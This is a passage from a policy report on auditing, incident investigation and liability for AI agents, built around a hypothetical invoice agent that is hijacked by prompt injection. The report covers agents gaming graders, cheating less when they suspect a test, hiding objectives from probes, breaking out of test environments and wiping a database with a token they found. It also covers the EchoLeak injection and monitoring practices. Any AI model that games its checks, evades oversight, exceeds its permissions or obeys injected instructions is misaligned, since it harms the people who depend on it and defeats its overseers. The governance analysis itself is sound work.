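The paper does accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias, for checking robustness against specified inputs, and for showing that a model has a capability. Its best example of a sound scheme is Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire whose claims are mostly limited to what tests can measure. Behavioural tests can also measure most of what the invoice company needs to know, including how often the agent misreads an amount or tries to exceed its payment limit.

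Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, because an agent that fails to break into a test computer may be incapable, badly instructed or holding back. Apparent successes also need checking. Lu and Bengio describe OpenAI's hacking tests in the summer of 2026, in which agents had to retrieve a secret code by exploiting a flaw. The agents found a way to calculate the code without exploiting the flaw, and the automatic grader checked only whether the code was correct.

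The argument about hidden objectives is right about a model that hides perfectly, but a model might hide imperfectly. Suppose that p is the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and q is the chance that a model with one would pass every test. If a model without one always passes, the probability after a clean result is:

p × q ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden objective, p, is 10% before testing, and q is the probability that a model with one would pass the tests. If q is 100%, a clean result leaves the probability of a hidden objective at 10%, so it provides no evidence. If q is 50%, a clean result lowers that probability to about 5%, and if q is 5%, to about 0.6%. Tests can therefore provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, though not proof. But nobody knows q, and it probably rises as models get better at recognising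 tests. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

Outside auditors may find more if they can examine a model's internals. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and those with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team without access to the data. The teams differed in more than their tools, so the result is stronger evidence for wider access than for any one technique.

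Probes have a similar weakness, because a developer could train a model to produce internal patterns that pass the probe while something else drives its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu call the risk of replacing one kind of weak assurance with another the strongest objection to their proposal. To address it, they would require three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Nobody has yet shown that independent auditors could reproduce such evidence with ordinary legal access, so Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot.

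The invoice company can avoid much of this problem by limiting the agent's permissions, since those limits apply whatever the agent's objectives are. The paper treats such controls as a separate question, because they limit risk only while they work. For most companies, though, whether the controls work is the more useful question, and an auditor can check it with ordinary tests.

### What happens when a model suspects a test

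During tests, models often write that they are probably being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. The newest measurements differ on the direction of this effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared tests with real use in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real work, so such tests can make an agent look less safe than it is.

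The agent's performance depended on what it believed the test was for. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. For example, a model that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

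A small experiment on Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, shows that a test can instead make an agent look better behaved than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

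The added sentence hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. The result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried the sentence on a single task. More worryingly, the same post reports that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the traps in a larger benchmark but exploited weaknesses in the grading of an ordinary programming task. A tester who used only the traps would have overestimated its honesty.

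Because the error can go either way, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. They can make tests harder to tell from real work, or plant harmless trial cases in real work, such as a fake invoice that pays into the company's own account. They can also compare test results with records from real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Outside testers would need access to those records, which contain customers' data, to do the same.

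### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence about auditors' independence comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential must send the regulator a yearly audit, and each normally chooses and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

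The audits were unreliable anyway. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for one, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a new system:

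1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

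Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

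No measure for AI agents yet has outcome evidence this good, since the researchers randomised the treatment and measured actual pollution. But they introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed, though they have non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in its own right. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

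The finding about incentives should apply fairly well to AI audits, because firms that audit AI companies also want their clients to hire them again. Repeat checks are harder to do on agents than on a chimney, which a second engineer can measure with the same equipment. Two testers may disagree about what makes an agent safe, and the agent may have changed in the ten days between their visits. Repeat checks on agents would need a saved copy of the configuration and an agreed set of tests.

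Another way to check an auditor would be to plant a fault. The organiser could hand over an agent with a secretly disabled payment limit, then see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, but consider repeat measurements a good substitute in their setting, where pollution varies on its own.

Gujarat's factories also knew the date of each audit visit in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, much as a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour for it. The repeat visits were unannounced, which is a reason to include unannounced samples of an agent's real work in any audit.

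### Who examines frontier models now

A handful of organisations test the most advanced models, usually before release and always by agreement with the developer. Seth and Sankarapu describe four of them:

| Evaluator | What it mainly tests | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Dangerous capabilities and performance on agent tasks, in over 30 models in 2024 and 2025 | The model's behaviour, with deeper voluntary access to some models |
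| METR, a US nonprofit | How long a task a model can complete on its own | The model's behaviour, under confidentiality agreements |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | The model's behaviour, plus documents from the developer |
| FAR.AI | Whether attackers can get past safeguards | The model's behaviour, plus some deeper access for particular tests |

Outside evaluators can find what a developer has missed or not yet reported. Lu and Bengio write that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, investigations by OpenAI and METR found that the incident had begun earlier and involved many more agents than the company first reported.

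A developer can narrow or end voluntary access. The evaluators' published reports mainly describe behaviour, so they seldom contain the internal evidence needed to support claims about hidden objectives. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. The critics have a point about the small number of organisations, but a conventional security firm may know a lot about networks and little about how a model behaves when it detects a possible test, so both kinds of expertise are necessary.

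Testing dangerous capabilities can cause harm. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October 2026, after making security changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. An evaluator therefore has to show that its systems are secure before a developer or the public can reasonably trust it with a powerful model.

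None of this work covers the invoice agent. The evaluators concentrate on frontier models, while thousands of companies build agents on those models with their own tools and permissions. Even among the 30 prominent products in Staufer and colleagues' survey, most had no public information about third-party testing.

### The auditors promised by 31 December

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published a list of them on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

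By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitment goes beyond testing, because an auditor can examine whether a company follows its own procedures. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, and those standards are internal, so each auditor may judge its client by a different rule. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published list also does not specify what the auditors may see or who will read their findings.

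Each company will hire its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. These auditors won't necessarily be dishonest, since the six companies are under far more public scrutiny than a textile plant in Surat and a large audit firm has a reputation to protect. But 29% of the Gujarat audits were false, even though auditors could lose their certification for false reports.

### What still has to be built

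**Auditors need an agreed standard** that gives them something specific to check. Lu and Bengio call for evidence that others can compare and reuse beyond the system that produced it. A first standard for agents could cover only what tests measure well: how often a published set of prompt injections succeeds, whether the stop control also revokes credentials, and whether the tools refuse requests outside the agent's permissions. Requiring an agent to be "free of hidden objectives" would mean asking auditors to certify something they can't currently check.

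Someone also has to judge whether auditors are competent. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine safety cases, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that others can trace changes. ISO 42006 already sets a standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, but there is no equally established scheme for people who test how agents behave. Since every auditor in the Gujarat experiment held a certificate, accreditation should include repeat checks of an auditor's work as well as an examination of its staff's qualifications.

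**Secure access.** An auditor who wants to look inside a model needs data that would also be valuable to a thief. Seth and Sankarapu suggest running the analysis in a sealed hardware environment, where the auditor can reproduce the developer's results without being able to copy the model. They consider this feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), though some of the analysis is not yet feasible for the largest ones. Secure access is much easier to arrange for the invoice agent. Its auditor could test a copy connected to fake suppliers and a fake payment service, and read a sample of the real logs on the company's premises.

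**Auditors' pay would need to be independent of the client.** Companies could pay fees into a common fund, which would assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed rate. If the fund repeated a random 20% of audits, an auditor who carried out 15 a year would have a 96% chance of having at least one checked. This could work for ordinary business agents, because many security and accounting firms could learn to audit them. It is less practical for frontier models while so few organisations can test them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas random assignment among only four or five evaluators would make little difference. A fund could still set their pay and stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

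**A duty to act on findings.** Gujarat's factories reduced their pollution because an accurate report could lead to a penalty. An auditor might report confidentially that the invoice agent can change bank details without approval, then find the same fault a year later. A contract could require the company to fix a serious fault within 30 days or switch the agent off, and require the auditor to tell the certifier if the company does neither. An insurer or a legislator could impose the same duty on companies that would not agree to it by contract.

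## How should agent incidents be reported and investigated?

Even a well-audited agent will sometimes cause harm, and other companies can avoid the same failure only if someone finds out what went wrong and tells them. Three US agencies published voluntary advice on this in October 2026, and researchers have described the records an investigator would need. Most of the institutions that could obtain those records do not exist yet. The usual model for such institutions is aviation, which offers good evidence that the right legal rules make people report far more, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes.

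### From a missing payment to a shared lesson

An incident system has to define which events people should report, save the evidence before it disappears, warn those affected, find the causes, and share the lessons. After the €4,800 theft, the company would have to copy its logs before routine deletion, ask the bank to freeze the money, and tell supplier 114 that a thief is using its name. Someone would then have to find out why the agent obeyed the email and alert other companies whose agents can edit bank details.

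These tasks need different information at different speeds. The bank needs an account number within minutes, whereas a researcher comparing hundreds of thefts needs the full record but can wait months. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) recommends tying reporting to stated public purposes. This is sensible because a single form would probably reach the bank too late and give the researcher too little detail.

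Agents make incidents harder to report and investigate because no single party has the whole record. In the invoice case, the company has the log of tool calls, the developer may have the model's written reasoning, the email provider has the original message, and the bank knows where the money went. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fragmentation across AI systems in general. Supplier 114 may be the first to notice the harm, but it knows only that an invoice is overdue, so it has no reason to suspect an AI agent or report one.

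Automatic monitoring cannot replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Which events count?

Existing definitions differ on whether the invoice theft counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

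A third definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current name for AI in general, and does not imply a system smarter than people. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act.

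| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | US agencies' control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction leads the agent to pay a thief | Yes | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it |
| A clerk blocks that payment in time | Yes, as near harm | No, but a hazard | No |
| The agent splits a genuine €9,600 bill into two payments to get around its limit | Probably not | No, at most a hazard | Yes, if the company considers it significant |

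Leaving out prompt injection makes some sense, because the theft already counts as a cybersecurity incident and companies have procedures for those. But a company then has to know the cause before it can classify the event. Just after a strange payment, staff may not know whether someone tricked the agent or it exceeded its task unprompted. A reporting rule would work better if it started from what staff can see, such as an unauthorised payment, and left the cause to the investigation.

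The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, and researchers disagree about whether to make reporting them compulsory. The workload could be manageable. If 10,000 companies each reported two near misses a month, an agency would receive 240,000 reports a year. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take about 35 full-time staff, if the reports were clear enough to assess that quickly.

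How to count incidents is also unsettled. If a flaw in one model causes the same small loss at 500 companies, a database could record one incident or 500. Recording the flaw once, with the number of companies affected, would preserve both facts.

### What investigators need to know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that safety-critical industries use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the material the agent reads. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply that agents think as people do, are visible faults in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking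 or misunderstanding something.

The theft had three causes: the scaffolding passed hidden text to the model, the agent could both read strangers' email and edit bank details, and the model treated a supplier's text as a command. Each cause suggests a different fix, often by a different party. The company can remove the agent's permission to edit bank details the same day, while the developer might need months to make the model more resistant to hidden instructions.

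To work out which causes mattered, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs**, covering the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters.
- **System documentation and access**, including the exact version and recent changes. A model update the week before the theft might explain why an agent that had always ignored such emails suddenly obeyed one.
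- **Tool information**, including what each tool allowed, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the less sensitive items and that developers and deployers keep the others for investigators who request them.

Investigators with access to the system can also run experiments instead of inferring the cause from the order of events in the log. Using the same model, instructions and tools, they could process the invoice 200 times with the hidden sentence and 200 times without it. If the agent changed the account 60 times in the first set and never in the second, the sentence would be the obvious cause. This method works only if the developer still has the version that was running at the time of the incident.

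The developer may soon delete its part of the record. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If supplier 114 first asked about its money after five weeks, the model's reasoning could already have been deleted, because nothing about the payment had looked like a violation. Some approved customers arrange for the developer to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers extend the default period once an investigation starts and keep logs longer for riskier work, such as financial decisions.

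Ezell and colleagues' framework is untested, but they illustrate the need for it with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not why the model complied or whether the fix was adequate.

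Public databases have the same limitation because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. They help identify broad trends, such as which sectors and types of harm appear most often in the news, but they seldom contain the logs or system details needed to explain a particular failure. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries, even though engineers would have to fix a different fault in each case.

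### The ten practices of October 2026

The US agencies published their practices on 16 October, after a summer in which agents from several companies broke out of test environments. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the advice applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the advice may also suit companies that deploy highly capable agents.

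| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
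| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

To prepare for incidents, companies should apply least privilege, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop an agent quickly. They should also close off places where an agent could leave copies of itself or communicate unseen, and assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Access limits have the strongest test evidence of any measure in the document. The second practice includes drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, and severity scores for incidents. The agencies list a common scoring method as future work, so two companies may still grade the same event differently.

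Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. To follow the agencies' advice, a company would have to narrow what its staff review, for example to attempted connections outside the approved list.

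Switching off the machine an agent runs on may erase evidence in its working memory, but leaving it on may allow more harm. For the invoice agent, staff could revoke the payment key first and then copy the logs and the agent's notes. Software can do some of this faster than people. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that detects an incident, contains the damage and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The system worked well for a coding agent, where people judged whether each response had succeeded. It could not remedy some incidents because the damage was irreversible.

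Before an agent resumes work after an incident, the company should confirm that its containment holds. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once staff have told them the risks. An engineer with a deadline may find it hard to keep an expensive test switched off.

The last three practices have different audiences. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly distinguishes a formal notice to a government body from a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Companies may be less candid in that exchange if they expect a regulator to see what they share.

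The practices draw on established cybersecurity guidance, so most are expert advice whose effects on agents are unproven. In early December they were only seven weeks old, so no one could yet have measured whether they reduce incidents.

### Does the advice leave victims out?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did consider victims, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes a channel for those parties to send reports and information to the company.

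The objection is stronger from the victim's position. The practices are voluntary, so a company can choose not to notify the organisation its agent broke into. The reporting channel helps only victims who know that something happened and whose agent did it. Victims may not notice a break-in, as in the 2026 Anthropic incidents.

Whoever has the agent's records must therefore have the duty to contact the victim. A useful warning would give the victim the times of the agent's actions, the network addresses it used, the systems it reached and the data it took, so that the victim could search its own records. The warning should also state whether the agent could still have access. A victim might reasonably distrust an account written by the company at fault, which is one reason to have an independent investigator.

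### What aviation has and has not measured

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

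A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can demand records and it publishes causes and recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Because it is independent of the aviation regulator, it can also criticise the regulator's mistakes.

The clearest measured effect is on the number of reports. In 2001 Denmark required confidential reporting of flight incidents and protected the people who reported them from punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Chance can't explain a 65-fold increase, but Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

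Evidence that airlines learn from incidents is more mixed. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that US airlines from 1990 to 2007 improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. A company might similarly treat a blocked payment as proof that its controls work and never ask why the agent attempted it.

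The fall in aviation deaths is harder to attribute to reporting and investigation. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of US industry and government, reported that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team used accident and incident data to choose its safety measures, so the data probably helped. But aircraft, warning systems and training also improved, and no comparable group of airlines went without reports and investigations.

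Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often incidents happen. In 2012, US government inspectors estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients. A rise in reports about agents could therefore mean more harm, more agents or more willingness to report.

Some features of aviation will not carry over to agents. A plane crash is hard to miss, and investigators know which aircraft to examine, whereas a person harmed by an agent may never learn that one was involved. One advantage with agents is that a developer can sometimes correct every copy of a model within a day. The case for investigating serious agent incidents, though strong, therefore rests on analogy rather than measured results.

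### Who could demand the records?

The most serious gap is the lack of a body that can order every party to preserve and hand over its records. Outside investigators of the July 2026 OpenAI incident depended on the company's cooperation. The closest US precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no power to compel companies to provide evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Without the power to obtain records, that board would also depend on companies' cooperation.

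*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a new group of 26 members of the House of Representatives plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to respond quickly to AI security incidents. These meetings could spread lessons, but an informal group of legislators cannot order a company to keep its logs.

Those who report incidents also need protection. An employee who discloses what an employer is hiding needs protection from dismissal. A company that reports its own near miss needs some assurance that it will not be punished for doing so, except where its conduct was deliberate or reckless. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They listed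 whistleblower protection as a measure deserving attention, but not as one of their minimum demands. Aviation's experience suggests it should have a higher priority, because a reporting system collects little information when people are afraid to use it.

A shared format would let investigators combine reports from different sources. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template has a field for the end date of an incident but doesn't define whether that means the day someone repaired the system or the day the harm stopped, and they propose a template of their own. CISA has added detail from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques to its cyber incident form, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The catalogue is better suited to describing a prompt injection than an agent that exceeded its task with no attacker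 involved. A rule on mandatory reporting is awaiting White House review.

The format also needs to record which party did what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Until someone settles those responsibilities, each party may assume that another will file the report.

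Investigators may also need evidence from other countries. A Spanish company might run the invoice agent on a Californian developer's model, and the agent might send money through a Lithuanian bank to a thief whose location is unknown. When an airliner crashes, an international convention determines which country leads the investigation and allows the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft to take part. The OECD has published a common list of questions for AI incident reports, but the list does not entitle investigators in Spain to the developer's logs in California.

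The company can reduce this problem through its contracts, which could require the developer and every tool provider to preserve records for 90 days, freeze them within an hour of a request, and cooperate with an agreed investigator. These terms would help in a dispute over the €4,800, but they would give no rights to a stranger whom the agent harmed.

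## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

An investigation can establish how the €4,800 left the company's account, but someone still has to bear the loss. In most countries that would probably be the company that deployed the agent. People who want the law to shift such losses argue that victims deserve compensation and that the threat of having to pay makes companies run safer agents. Fairness alone can justify compensation, but the claim about safety needs evidence, and for AI agents there are only arguments so far.

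### Where the €4,800 would fall

Under contract law, the company still owes supplier 114 the money, because paying a thief does not normally cancel a debt. The supplier might share the loss if its carelessness helped the thief, for example by letting someone take over its email account. A US appeals court took this approach in 2018, after a car dealer sent more than $700,000 to a hacker who had taken over the selling dealer's email. It told the lower court to decide whether either dealer had been careless and, if both had, to divide the loss.

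| Party | Why it might pay | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Company (deployer) | It owes the supplier, and it let one agent read strangers' email and edit bank details | Nothing, unless it can pass the loss on |
| Developer | Its model obeyed a hidden instruction | Limits in the contract, and weak legal protection against purely financial loss |
| Tool provider | Its database accepted a change that nobody had approved | The company chose the permissions |
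| Bank | It sent the money to a thief's account | The request carried the company's valid credential |
| Supplier | Its carelessness may have helped the thief | Often there was none |

The company's contract with the developer probably limits what it can claim. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, if the company pays €200 a month for the agent, it could recover at most €2,400, half its loss.

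Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but it mainly protects against injury and property damage. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a leading summary of US law under which people have no general duty to avoid accidentally causing others purely financial loss. The stolen payment is such a loss. The paper suggests that the law might extend liability to these losses when an agent acts unlawfully.

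Under product liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that applies this rule to software, including AI, and makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but companies can't use it to recover stolen money.

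The bank has a good defence because the company's own software requested the payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. The warning would help only if the company's software stopped the payment instead of leaving the decision to the agent. In the UK, a payment may still count as authorised after a fraudster has deceived the agent that made it, even though the customer exercised no judgement at that moment (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

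Cards protect customers better than bank transfers do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer first, then passes the loss to the merchant unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorised the purchase. Authorisation is harder to prove when an agent places the order. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, and the AI company's record shows the instruction not to buy. Both records are accurate, but they aren't enough to decide who should pay.

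The thief should pay if they can be found, but a claim against them for deceit might fail. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* describes a case where the Danish tax authority, SKAT, sued over payouts from an automated system that paid whenever someone submitted a completed form. The court held that exploiting the system did not amount to deceiving it. A model that reads a false instruction and acts on it is more like a deceived clerk than that system was, but the company would still have to persuade a court of this.

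### Foreseeability, fault and many hands

The invoice company at least has contracts with most of the other parties, but a stranger may have none. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran into a credential problem in April 2026 while working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and wiped the storage volume that held the live database. A car rental firm with missing bookings could blame PocketOS for leaving the token there, Cursor for building the agent, Anthropic for the model, or the cloud provider for accepting the command.

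When several parties contribute to a harm, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Many legal systems reduce it by letting a victim collect full compensation from any one of the wrongdoers, leaving them to settle their shares among themselves. But the victim still has to prove that at least one of them was at fault, and most of the evidence is in logs those parties hold.

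Negligence also usually covers only foreseeable harm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) questions whether this limit suits agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict. A developer could argue that nobody expected an agent to search unrelated files for a token. Each publicised incident weakens this argument, and *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy) warns companies that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct as foreseeable. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, so the invoice company could hardly call it unforeseeable.

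Fault is harder to judge. By one well-known economic test, it is careless to skip a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent, and L is the size of that loss. Suppose that one in 500 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent and that each fraud costs €4,800. The expected loss is €9.60 per request, so it would be careless to skip a phone call that costs €5 in staff time. The test is much less useful for judging the developer, because nobody knows how much another month of safety training would reduce P.

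Juries may not reason this way. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports research in which jurors gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. If few companies separate their agents' permissions, a jury might accept that as normal. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne) points out that some harm may remain even when everyone has taken reasonable care, and that negligence law then gives the victim nothing.

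### How an AI agent differs from an employee

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes on the job, even if the employer was careful. This rule does not directly apply to AI agents, because an agent in US agency law has to be a person, an organisation or another body with legal capacity. Kolt therefore draws ideas from agency law without treating it as already binding on AI agents.

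Much of what restrains human agents has no equivalent for software. A bonus or the threat of prison can influence a clerk, but an AI agent does not by default value money or freedom. Developers could perhaps train agents to care about their own money, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Penalties also do little to prevent harm caused by incompetence. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they are not competent at an unfamiliar task, whereas human agents often cause it because they are disloyal.

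Copying agency law without changes could also make supervision worse. A principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for the agent's wrongs partly because the principal controls the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a company could then escape liability by leaving its agents uncontrolled. Kolt would instead divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and pay for it. In the invoice case, the company needed only minutes to remove the agent's permission to edit bank details, while the developer has more money and could make the model more resistant for every customer. This test might therefore split the loss between them.

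### The first decisions and laws

Courts have so far been reluctant to excuse companies for their AI's errors. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Both cases concerned false statements, not payments or other actions.

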